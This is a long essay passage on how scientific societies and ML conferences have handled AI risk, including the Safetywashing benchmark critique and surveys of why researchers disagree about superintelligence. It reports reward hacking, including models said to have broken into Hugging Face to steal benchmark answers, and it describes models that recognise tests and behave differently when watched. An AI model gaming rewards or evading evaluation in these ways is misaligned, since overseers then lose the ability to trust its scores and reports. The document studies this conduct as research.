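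The Royal Society published a summary note on 16 November. According to the Society's description, which the computer scientist Richard DeMillo reprinted in *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026) on his blog, Number 10, the note records some of the main points and reflects "the range of views expressed about how mathematics may change". DeMillo had been writing about proofs being produced faster than people can check and absorb them, and he welcomed the note as recognition of that problem.

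| What the signatories wanted | What the Society provided |
|---|---|
| A public statement that the pace of AI is an emergency | A public meeting and a note of the range of views |
| A warning about humanity and civilisation | A discussion of research, publishing and careers in mathematics |
| Pressure on government and the media | A recording and a summary that anyone can consult |

The Society acted quickly for an academy, holding the meeting six weeks after the letter and publishing the note less than three weeks later. It also gave one of the letter's main advocates a platform, and Green, who helped to organise the meeting, presumably thought it worth holding. But the subject had changed from the future of humanity to the future of mathematics, which was closer to the medallists' complaint than to the Fellows'. The signatories wanted ministers to hear that Britain's leading scientists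 considered AI an emergency, but a minister who reads a note reflecting a range of views learns instead that mathematicians are thinking hard about AI.

Nurse had reasons to hesitate. The Society has about 1,800 Fellows and Foreign Members, so the 42 were a little over 2 percent of the membership, and all were mathematicians. The Fellowship also includes Geoffrey Hinton, who wants superintelligence prohibited, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who run companies that are building advanced AI. An emergency declaration would have committed the whole membership to a judgement about extinction that the mathematicians were not specially qualified to make.

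A narrower statement would have been easier to defend. The Society could say in its own name that AI's recent results in mathematics are real, that they came much faster than most mathematicians expected, and that people without a financial interest have checked them. Its Fellows are among the people best qualified to judge this, and such a statement would help a government that still suspects AI companies of exaggerating.

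### Why societies hold meetings

The same autumn, the Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, a newer British body, published a report on the same subject. Its summary, quoted by Tao (2026) in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, says that human expertise will be crucial for choosing questions, supplying key ideas and judging AI's results. The report sets priorities for education, independent verification and access to AI. Smith (2026) notes in *AIhub monthly digest* that the Stanford study Horvitz founded also released a new report that November.

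The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), part of the Computing Research Association in the United States, held a series of roundtables with AAAI Fellows and other AI researchers to complement AAAI's panel. CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) attributes its ideas to the people who wrote it, not to those they consulted. AAAI's former presidents and its 2025 panel had added similar disclaimers. An organisation can publish such a document without asking its members to agree with it.

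A disclaimer is also honest when members disagree. AI Impacts' 2023 survey found researchers split over whether AI should progress faster or more slowly. A society that took either side would misrepresent many of its members, and some would leave. Many members also work for the companies concerned, including Rossi at IBM and Horvitz at Microsoft. Even if they all act in good faith, a unanimous call to restrain the industry would be hard to get.

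Societies also have a reputation to protect. They can't pass laws or switch off a data centre, so their influence depends mostly on being trusted. In his 2026 Anniversary Day address, quoted in *The Musk-shaped holes in the Anniversary Day Address* (Curry, 2026), Nurse said that the Royal Society's authority is based on "its independence and the quality of its Fellowship". If the Society declared an emergency and nothing happened, people might take its next warning, about a pandemic for example, less seriously. Few would blame it if it only held a meeting and a disaster followed. The officers of a society therefore have more to lose from a false alarm than from failing to warn of a real danger, although for everyone else that failure could be far worse.

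AAAI has rarely taken positions, which is probably another reason it is unlikely to take one on human extinction. Its website lists two presidential panels, from 2008–09 and 2025, and two past policy reports, from 1994 and 1995, on intelligent systems and national infrastructure.

Reports and meetings are useful when a subject changes slowly. AAAI's panel took most of a year, and in 1995 a report of that kind would have stayed reliable for some time. But a panel on AI and mathematics that started in January 2026, when Avigad still saw no substantial impact, would have had to discard its first draft before reporting that autumn. A society could respond more quickly by asking its members the same few questions every six months and publishing the answers with the response rate. Governments would learn what the members think and how fast their opinions are changing, and the society would not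 have to take a side.

Scientific academies do take sides when the evidence is strong enough. In June 2005 the Royal Society and ten other national academies told world leaders that climate change was real and called for prompt action to reduce its causes. By then the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published three assessments over eleven years, so the academies could endorse work that thousands of scientists had already examined. Research on whether people could control a superintelligence is much younger and less settled. The mathematicians who wrote to Nurse feared that AI was moving too fast for anyone to wait for that research to mature.

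## How did safety research win a place at the main conferences?

Much of the research on controlling advanced AI now appears at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, next to papers on translation and image recognition. Little of it appeared there before 2016, because people who worried about superintelligence were writing about machines that nobody could experiment on. Researchers changed this by restating the worries as problems they could study and score in existing systems. This won them readers and reviewers, but it also affected which worries they studied.

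### Five problems for a cleaning robot

The turning point was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They noted that public discussion had concentrated on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligence with the wrong goal. They wrote that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents, and that invoking them could lead to needless speculation. They defined an accident as harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. They listed five problems and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

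| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own camera, because it earns reward for seeing no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away somebody's phone, because nobody has time to check every item |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out ways to clean |
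| Distributional shift | Use habits it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

A robot doesn't have to be intelligent to do any of these things, so researchers could start work at once. But Amodei and colleagues expected the same problems to matter more as AI systems became more capable and independent. Researchers could therefore see a reason to work on them whether they feared superintelligence or thought it was nonsense.

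### From King Midas to a vase

The problem of side effects shows how researchers turned a concern about superintelligence into a task they could score. Stuart Russell had warned that a system told to optimise a few things will often push whatever its objective leaves out to extremes. A superintelligence pursuing a harmless-sounding goal might destroy most of what people value, but nobody can test that by experiment.

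Anyone can run a small version of this problem. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for moving a box across a room and loses 1 point for each step, and a vase stands in the way. Going straight through takes four steps and going around takes six, so the robot breaks the vase, which earns it 6 points instead of 4. The programmer can make going around the better choice by subtracting 3 points for a broken vase, but a real room contains hundreds of things a robot could damage, and nobody can list them all.

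Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the environment. The simplest version measures how far the room is from its original state. This fails because the robot would resist every change, including a person picking up the vase to put flowers in it. A better version compares the room with what it would have looked like if the robot had stood still, but standing still isn't always harmless, such as when the robot is already carrying something heavy. They also considered penalising the robot for having influence, using a measure from information theory. A button that cuts off power to a million homes counts for only one bit by that measure, because the robot can either press it or not.

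They proposed an experiment to compare such ideas. An agent has to move a block through a room full of vases, and its reward doesn't depend on them. The room changes at random every time, so the agent can't memorise a safe route. Researchers can count the broken vases, try another penalty, and see whether the number falls. For reward hacking, they suggested environments in which an agent can distort its own perceptions so that it appears to be doing well. For scalable oversight, they suggested Atari games in which the agent sees its real score only a few times.

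*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into small games on a grid. In each game, the agent learns from a visible reward, while the researchers keep a hidden score of how well it does what they wanted. Two standard algorithms learned to collect the visible reward but failed on the games where it differed from the hidden score. The researchers had expected this, since neither algorithm had a way to handle the difference. They hoped later versions of the games could become a standard set of safety tests.

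A penalty that fails on a grid will probably fail elsewhere, so such tests can eliminate bad ideas with little effort. Passing them is much weaker evidence that a penalty works, because a game with a few dozen squares has few loopholes for an agent to find. The original worry was about a system that could find loopholes its designers had not imagined.

Work on oversight was the first to succeed on a large scale. In 2017 Paul Christiano, one of the six, and several colleagues trained agents by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which behaviour they preferred. People had to judge less than 1 percent of what the agents did. By 2022 OpenAI was using the same method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make language models follow instructions, and companies came to use it in building chatbots.

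### The impact statement and what replaced it

In 2020 NeurIPS required every author to write about the possible good and bad effects of their paper on society. For *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words. The longest statement, in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, was 4,337 words, and the shortest were just "Not applicable". NeurIPS allowed this answer for very theoretical work, and about 10 percent of all authors opted out in this or a similar way. The figure was 25 percent for theory papers and 1 percent for papers on the social side of machine learning.

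The requirement clearly changed what people wrote. Hardly any of the famous earlier papers that Birhane and colleagues examined had mentioned a possible harm. But the 2020 authors still emphasized benefits, using words like "positive" an average of 4.6 times per statement and words like "negative" 3.6 times. The count is crude, since an author who promises "no negative effects" adds to the second number. Ashurst and colleagues concluded that authors had reasons to play down harms and little incentive to think hard about them.

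NeurIPS also introduced ethics review in 2020. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) report that the organisers sent 13 papers to ethics advisers, rejected four and conditionally accepted seven.

The compulsory statement lasted one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance but also more freedom in how they discussed their work's effects on society. Authors now had to state in a checklist whether they had discussed possible negative effects, but they could answer "no" without risking rejection for it. The 2020 statements had not counted towards the page limit. In 2021 any discussion did count, and although the organisers raised the limit from eight pages to nine, authors could use the extra page for other material, such as another experiment.

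Ethics review continued at NeurIPS. Ethics reviewers gave advice, and the programme chairs kept the power to reject a paper in extreme cases. In 2023 the conference published a code of ethics. That year reviewers flagged 502 papers, or 3.77 percent of submissions, compared with 474, or 4.37 percent, the year before (NeurIPS, 2023). A flag is only a request for a second opinion, so these figures don't show how many papers had a serious problem.

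None of these rules deals well with superintelligence. Beygelzimer and colleagues gave as examples disinformation, surveillance, pollution from training large models, unfairness, and threats to privacy and security, all harms that one paper might plausibly make worse. If researchers ever build a superintelligence, they will probably rely on thousands of papers, most of which contributed very little. Researchers who each publish a small advance, such as a slightly faster training method, can therefore all honestly write that their own paper makes no difference to human survival.

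### Room for argument

For a long time, arguments about where AI is heading were hard to publish at machine-learning conferences because they had no new results to report. ICML opened a track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. Engelhardt and Gorman (2025), who chaired the NeurIPS track, credited ICML's track as the inspiration in *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*. The 2025 NeurIPS instructions told reviewers to judge whether a position deserved more attention, regardless of whether they agreed with it, and welcomed "controversial topics".

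Getting in was still difficult. According to NeurIPS (2025), the organisers received nearly 700 submissions, considered 496 and accepted 40. That is about 8 percent of those considered, compared with roughly a quarter in the main track. The organisers had wanted to give a few papers a lot of attention, but authors complained that the track was exclusive and offered too few points of view. About 35 percent of reviewers did not respond, so decisions came late and some authors missed the chance to submit elsewhere.

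For 2026, NeurIPS (2026) promised acceptance standards closer to those of the other tracks, with more weight on how well authors argue and less on whether a paper will start a discussion. Authors may use reasoning as evidence, but they must base claims about AI systems on technical research, and the urgency of a position "does not justify a lack of rigorous argument". These rules apply equally to papers that warn of extinction and papers that dismiss it. NeurIPS also encourages authors to answer the best objections to their position and wants them to state that position in the title.

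Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, did both at ICML. Their group of 16 included Margaret Mitchell, who had signed the *Stochastic Parrots* reply to the pause letter. They argued that AGI makes six existing problems in AI research worse:

- People use the word as if they agreed on its meaning, although they don't.
- Vague goals lead to badly designed experiments.
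- Researchers present choices about what counts as intelligence as purely technical, when they also involve values.
- Money or luck can make a goal popular without anyone showing that it is worthwhile.
- Talk of generality lets developers put off deciding what a system is for.
- Many of the people and academic disciplines affected have no say in the goal.

Their best evidence is about the first problem. In December 2024 journalists reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The definition in OpenAI's public charter has no profit threshold. A researcher trying to build AGI could be working towards either definition or neither.

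Blili-Hamelin and colleagues wanted researchers to adopt many specific goals and to involve more people in choosing them. They considered the objection that AGI just needs a better definition, and admitted that careful definitions exist and that one might avoid the problems they describe. But they argued that people like AGI because it would give the whole field a single goal, which conflicts with having many, and that the word has attracted so much hype that no definition can rescue it.

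The argument about a single goal is reasonable. The argument about hype would apply equally to "artificial intelligence", a term that marketers have misused just as badly and that the conference where the paper appeared still uses. More importantly for superintelligence, the frontier labs don't need the field's approval to aim for AGI, so even if every academic took the paper's advice, somebody would still have to work out what happens if the labs succeed.

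Few position papers look that far ahead. Yang, Li and Liu (2026), in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, used a language model to classify 191 submissions from the two conferences. Three-quarters proposed changes to an existing practice, such as a benchmark. Seventeen percent argued for a new direction, and only four papers, or 2 percent, mainly predicted where the field was going. Only one paper stated what observation would undermine its position.

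A human annotator who had not seen the language model's labels agreed with them 81 percent of the time. Because three-quarters of the papers were in one category, two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree about 60 percent of the time, so the agreement corrected for chance is only about 0.53 out of 1. Even so, the gap between 75 and 17 percent is too wide to be the result of labelling mistakes.

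Yang and colleagues suspect that reviewers prefer claims they can check. A reviewer can test whether a benchmark has a flaw, but has to guess whether the field should spend ten years on a new problem. But their figures don't show this preference. Papers arguing for a new direction averaged 6.29 on a ten-point scale, and papers proposing changes averaged 6.24. The shortage of papers arguing for new directions probably begins earlier, when researchers decide what to write, although rejected papers that were withdrawn aren't public, and including them might change the result.

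Yang and colleagues also compared the submissions with papers that had changed the field's direction, most of which reported results. They described *Concrete Problems* as the closest of these to a pure position paper, but noticed that it proposed experiments for each problem, so readers who were persuaded had something to do next.

### A workshop on recursive self-improvement

In April 2026, seventeen years after the AAAI panel had played down an intelligence explosion, ICLR held a workshop in Rio de Janeiro on how to build AI systems that improve themselves. According to the official ICLR description, recursive self-improvement is moving "from thought experiments to deployed AI systems". The organisers wanted evidence of "loops that actually get better". They included Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had designed a theoretical self-improving program in the early 2000s. Tencent and Meta sponsored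 the workshop.

The organisers accepted 110 papers, according to ICLR's *Accepted Papers*. ICLR's *Oral Session II* (2026) includes a talk on PostTrainBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can carry out post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Post-training is one part of the loop Good described.

Safety had a modest place in the programme. The workshop's official description mentions governing the loops, but safety is not one of its five themes. On the workshop's website, ICLR lists safety as one of six themes and gives as examples whether a system stays stable over a long period and whether an update makes it worse. An engineer needs to solve these problems before a self-improving system can be useful. Six months later, Conitzer's working group at the FAR.AI event faced the different question of whether anyone should start such a system.

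The same imbalance appears in the literature. Of the 1,250 papers on self-improvement that Chen and colleagues surveyed, 139 were about automating research, and only 60, or just under 5 percent, were about theory, limits and safety combined. They had added 379 of the papers through extra searches for particular methods, but without those, that share would still be at most 7 percent. The biggest gap they found was a lack of measurements of self-improvement good enough for regulators to use.

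NeurIPS opens its 2026 conference in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December. *AI-Native Academia @ NeurIPS 2026*, an Atlanta workshop on how AI is affecting research, is due to include a panel of programme chairs from NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and two other large conferences to discuss how to redesign them now that AI can do much of the work. The chairs are treating automated research as a practical problem for organisers, whatever they think about superintelligence.

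### When a safety score measures capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) questioned the construct validity of safety benchmarks, asking whether they measured safety or just how capable a model was. Several of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction the year before, so the criticism came from people who took the danger seriously.

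They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score. They took the models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled each benchmark so that all 12 had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the results on which the models differ most. That sum was the capability score, and it accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, because models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

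Next they ranked the models by capability and by safety benchmark score, and used Spearman's correlation to measure how well the two rankings matched. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. With five models it is 1 − 6*S*/120, where *S* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. If the rankings differ only in the order of the top two models, *S* is 2 and the correlation is 0.9.

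The table gives some of the results. On every benchmark a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
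| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

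For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so the first five benchmarks in the table track general capability at least as well as a typical capability test does. Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated highly with general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety, which the researchers called safetywashing.

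Benchmarks with similar names can measure quite different things. Larger models score higher on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can identify what people consider wrong. But more capable models did worse on MACHIAVELLI, which tests whether a model behaves well when bad behaviour is rewarded.

Even the formula used to measure calibration can matter. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 90 percent of the time when it says it is 90 percent sure. Suppose one model gets 90 percent of questions right and always reports 90 percent confidence, while another gets 60 percent right and always reports 60. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.09 and the second has a score of 0.24. The Brier score here is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result. Lower is better, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated. Across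 the chat models, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, while a measure of calibration alone had a correlation of 0.20.

These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 26 models, many of them closely related. The 0.33 for Discrim-Eval, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. The high correlations are more certain, but they describe the chat models of 2024 and might not hold for much more capable ones.

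A defender of the benchmarks could also say that a safety property is still valuable even if larger models have more of it. Ren and colleagues largely agree, and conclude that researchers should work on problems that greater capability won't solve. This is good advice if the trend continues. If truthfulness improved with capability up to some level and then got worse, researchers who had moved on to other problems would be slow to notice.

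Another reply concerns GPQA. Its makers wanted to test ways of supervising a model that knows more than its supervisor, so they needed questions so hard that a non-expert could not check the answers. Such an experiment measures how much a method helps the supervisor, and the model's own score is only the starting point. Ren and colleagues answer that people ignore instructions about how to use a benchmark once it becomes popular. Their example is BBQ, a test of social bias. Its makers say clearly that one half of it mainly measures reading comprehension, but Google DeepMind had reported that half as a safety result.

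They recommended that anyone publishing a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. In 2025 Ren and several of the same researchers followed up with MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty separately from accuracy. They ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then give it a reason to say something else. The model counts as lying if it denies what it knows to be true, but as honest if it repeats a mistaken belief. They found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, which an ordinary test of truthfulness could not have shown.

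### Models that recognise a test

Separating safety from capability doesn't help if a model behaves differently because it suspects a test, and newer models increasingly recognise tests. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90 percent of test cases, and misbehaves in 1 percent of cases when it suspects one and in 10 percent when it doesn't. Testers would record misbehaviour in 1.9 percent of cases, but users might see it in about 10 percent, because their requests don't look like tests. A model can also suspect a test and behave no differently, so suspicion alone doesn't show that a safety score is wrong, but it does make a good score harder to trust.

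### Two verdicts on measurement

There is a strong case that measurement made safety research respectable and cumulative. Amodei and colleagues predicted in 2016 that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. Ten years later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a benchmark, a much larger-scale version of the cleaning robot switching off its camera. By then, researchers had a name for the behaviour and years of experiments on it. They could also correct each other in a way that the arguments of 2014 had not allowed. Ren and colleagues, for example, showed with numbers anyone could check that half the field's benchmarks were misleading.

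The opposite view is that researchers have kept the parts of the problem that fit a benchmark and neglected the rest. Human feedback, the 2016 agenda's great success, also made chatbots much easier to sell, and by Ren and colleagues' figures the usual tests of it mostly track capability. At the ICLR workshop, the question of whether an update makes a self-improving system worse had replaced the question of whether to build one. Ren and colleagues go further and say that "alignment theory", which derives research problems from possible disasters, is counterproductive. They want empirical measurement to replace it, although they accept that speculation can help identify ways AI might fail.

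That speculation can identify problems early, such as AI systems recognising tests, which is now one of the main difficulties that safety testers face. Amodei and colleagues discussed "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that would reveal a cheating agent, and warned that a capable enough agent might "see through" the trap and avoid it while doing harm elsewhere. In 2016 no system could do this, so nobody could have measured it, and a strict requirement for evidence would have excluded the warning.

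Measurement has worked well for faults that already appear in the systems researchers can test, but it helps much less with faults that will appear only when a model can outwit its testers. People who feared superintelligence worried most about the latter. Researchers still have to reason about these before they have the evidence, and they can now publish that reasoning in the position-paper tracks. In 2025, only four of the 191 papers that Yang and colleagues examined were mainly about what would happen next.

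## Why do researchers who see the same evidence disagree?

Researchers can accept the same benchmark scores, read the same accounts of the Hugging Face break-in, and still disagree about whether superintelligence is a serious danger. Worried researchers often say that sceptics don't know the safety literature. Sceptics reply that worried researchers work for companies that profit from excitement, or belong to a community whose members keep persuading each other. A few researchers have tested parts of these explanations.

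### Do sceptics know less about safety?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked AI experts what they believed and what they knew about safety research. Field, then a fellow on a Cambridge programme for AI safety research, emailed 1,090 people. Most had published papers at NeurIPS, and the others included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers on the same Cambridge programme. About 10 percent (111 people) replied. Two-thirds of them were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers.

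Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, then said how far they agreed with nine statements. Their answers formed two loose clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always switch off, and they thought the risk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control. The clusters overlap, since 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

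Many respondents barely knew the safety terms.

| Safety term | Meaning | Had at most heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different goals tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |
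| Coherent extrapolated volition | Designing AI to do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

Field writes in the abstract that 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. More had heard of it than the abstract suggests.

People who knew the terms were less likely to see AI as a tool. Fifteen percent of those familiar with scalable oversight thought people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

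The survey can't establish this, because concern could just as easily lead people to read about safety. A person's job could also explain both the concern and the reading. About 25 respondents were familiar with scalable oversight, so 15 percent is about four people. If those 25 included all ten safety researchers, and none of the ten thought that people could always switch AI off, leaving them out would raise the share to four out of 15, or 27 percent, and shrink the gap between the groups by almost half.

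The correlations are also weak. The strongest, between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing in the off switch, was −0.30, so one accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in the other. Knowing the safety terms had almost no correlation with thinking that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly specialised machine learning topic, were more likely to think that AGI is too far away to worry about (a correlation of 0.28). A sceptic could argue from this that people worry because they don't understand machine learning, and that argument would be as good as the one about safety terms.

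Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents read one of four passages, chosen at random: a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older warning about several technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, or a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. None of the passages changed opinions much. This is a more direct test of whether information causes concern, but it is a weak one because only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per passage, and five minutes of reading shouldn't be expected to have as much effect as a course.

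### Frontier labs and universities

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the others came from non-profits and elsewhere in industry.

Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of them feared that it would bring other dangers sooner. Eighteen described it as amplifying other risks, and 17 thought AI would advance faster than people could understand or regulate it. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

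The lab researchers and the academics disagreed mostly about how much remains to be discovered. This affects any predicted date, though Field and colleagues did not publish dates for each group. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because even experts can't reliably recognise such ideas in advance. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) reports that across all the interviews, 12 of the 21 people with a clear view expected existing trends to be enough.

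Academics were also more sceptical about explosive growth, although 16 of the 25 people interviewed had some technical doubts about it. There were exceptions in both groups. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one lab researcher rejected the idea that self-improvement will begin suddenly, saying it is already happening gradually.

Field and colleagues describe a split over governance that ran across the whole sample rather than between labs and universities. People disagreed about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments. A forecaster said that the more precisely someone defines a limit, the less it matches the danger it is supposed to represent. A lab researcher thought verifying that everyone was complying would be a nightmare. Almost everyone favoured transparency, such as compulsory reporting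 on how far a company has automated its research.

The figure of 20 out of 25 can't be generalised to the whole field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and chose many because they had worked on self-improving AI. They found ten through recommendations and a training programme for safety researchers that also funded the study. They spent most of an hour asking about automated AI research. In the UCL survey, which left the topic open, far fewer people raised existential risk. Field and colleagues also used Claude, which is made by one of the companies under discussion, to sort the answers behind several of the counts. They did not measure how closely a second person would have agreed with the sorting.

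The interviews are better evidence of how the two workplaces differ. People at frontier labs said that they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement and that their leaders encouraged it. One doctoral student said that an academic who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that criticism is expected in university culture, and that people who don't criticise seem not to know enough.

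Field's 2026 article lists three explanations that interviewees gave for the split. People who believe in the technology are more likely to join the labs. Lab staff have seen earlier objections become outdated as their own models improved. Labs answer to investors, who reward bold claims, while academics answer to reviewers. The second explanation challenges the idea that everyone sees the same evidence, because lab staff may use a model months before anyone outside hears of it.

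It is hard to tell from interviews with people who already work at labs whether they held their views before joining or formed them there. A better test is whether people outside the labs change their minds when the evidence reaches them. In 2026, mathematicians such as Jeremy Avigad did so within months. Some of the gap between labs and universities therefore probably comes from access to evidence, and should narrow as results become public. Working in industry doesn't by itself seem to make researchers more worried, since industry respondents to AI Impacts' survey were no more worried than the rest, though probably few of them worked at frontier labs.

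### Who gains from which belief?

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, argued that people could use scepticism about superintelligence as a political tool. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims at better understanding, from politicised scepticism, which has other aims. His main precedent was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted doubt about the link between smoking and cancer to avoid regulation. Other industries later copied it. Baum thought AI companies might do the same once superintelligence looked profitable. He thought the tactic could work especially well in AI because many of the experts are the people whom regulation would restrict, whereas tobacco growers were not the experts on smoking and cancer.

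Baum also wrote that, after the funding cuts of the 1970s and 1980s, academic AI researchers had reason to play down grand predictions that might embarrass the field again. He found only hints of politicised scepticism when he was writing and thought most of the debate was honest. He also recognised that a company could instead express concern to look responsible.

Critics accuse the leading labs of that opposite tactic today. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* calls it safety-washing, in which executives warn that AI could be catastrophic and then present their own company as the one that should build it first. But the article also contains evidence for Baum's original worry. A former OpenAI researcher said that staff there had to meet a much higher standard to publish claims about AI's downsides than claims about how good it would be. A company can apparently benefit from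 talking about the dangers of AI in general while discouraging papers about the dangers of its own AI.

Almost every group has something to gain from either belief.

| Group | Possible gain from saying superintelligence is near | Possible gain from saying it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | A higher valuation, more investment and a say in the rules | Less regulation |
| Safety organisations | Grants, recruits and political attention | Acceptance by sceptical colleagues |
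| University researchers | Students and money for safety projects | Standing among peers, and continued demand for other methods |

The financial interests are large enough to matter. Labs depend on investors, and a startup founder told Field and colleagues that labs need to raise another $20 billion every year. Staff who own shares gain if buyers believe the company is close to automating research. On the other side, Coefficient Giving, a foundation with strong ties to effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls transformative AI. Transformer discloses that the foundation is also its main funder. Sceptics have financial interests too. Yann LeCun chairs a company that is developing an alternative to language models, so he benefits if investors agree with him that language models aren't enough.

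Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue*, add that a small group of wealthy industrialists seems to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. If so, some scepticism about the companies may go unpublished.

A speaker's interest in making a claim affects how much anyone should learn from hearing it, though it doesn't make the claim false. Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that a company is close to automating its research. If it is, its chief executive will say so 90 percent of the time, and if it isn't, he will still say so 80 percent of the time, because investors like to hear it. His announcement should raise your estimate only to 22 percent (0.18/0.82). Suppose instead that a professor with no stake in the company examines the same work. She would say the company was close 50 percent of the time if it was, and 10 percent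 if it wasn't. Hearing this from her should raise your estimate from 20 to 56 percent (0.10/0.18).

This is why it mattered that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google and that the mathematicians were independent of AI companies. It also explains why sceptics are more convincing when they admit that an AI result surprised them. Motives matter much less once the evidence is public, since others can check a proof without knowing who paid for it.

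### What labels do

The arguments about interests often come with labels such as "hype", "science fiction" and "doomer". *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) is useful for thinking about them. Gieryn, a sociologist, studied how scientists separate science from other activities in practice, whereas philosophers had long looked for a property that sets science apart. In what he called boundary work, scientists credit science with certain qualities and contrast it with a rival activity that lacks them, usually when authority, money or independence is at stake.

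One of Gieryn's examples is John Tyndall, who ran the Royal Institution in Victorian London. Tyndall described science as practical and based on observed facts when he was competing with the clergy, and as pure theory when he was competing with engineers, who had built the steam engine without much help from scientists. Both descriptions were true, so Gieryn doesn't accuse him of bad faith for choosing the one that helped him in each argument.

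Gieryn identified three purposes of boundary work: extending a profession's authority into new areas, excluding rivals with labels such as "pseudo" or "amateur", and protecting scientists' independence by blaming outsiders for the consequences of their work. All three have parallels in AI. Safety researchers such as Roman Yampolskiy extend their authority when they say that expertise in building AI doesn't make someone an expert in its safety, just as a software developer isn't necessarily a cybersecurity expert. Michael I. Jordan excluded rivals when he said that the worried young people at AI companies were often not really engineers. A company protects its independence if it tells investors that its model can replace researchers, but tells regulators that the model is only a tool and that blame for misuse lies with the user.

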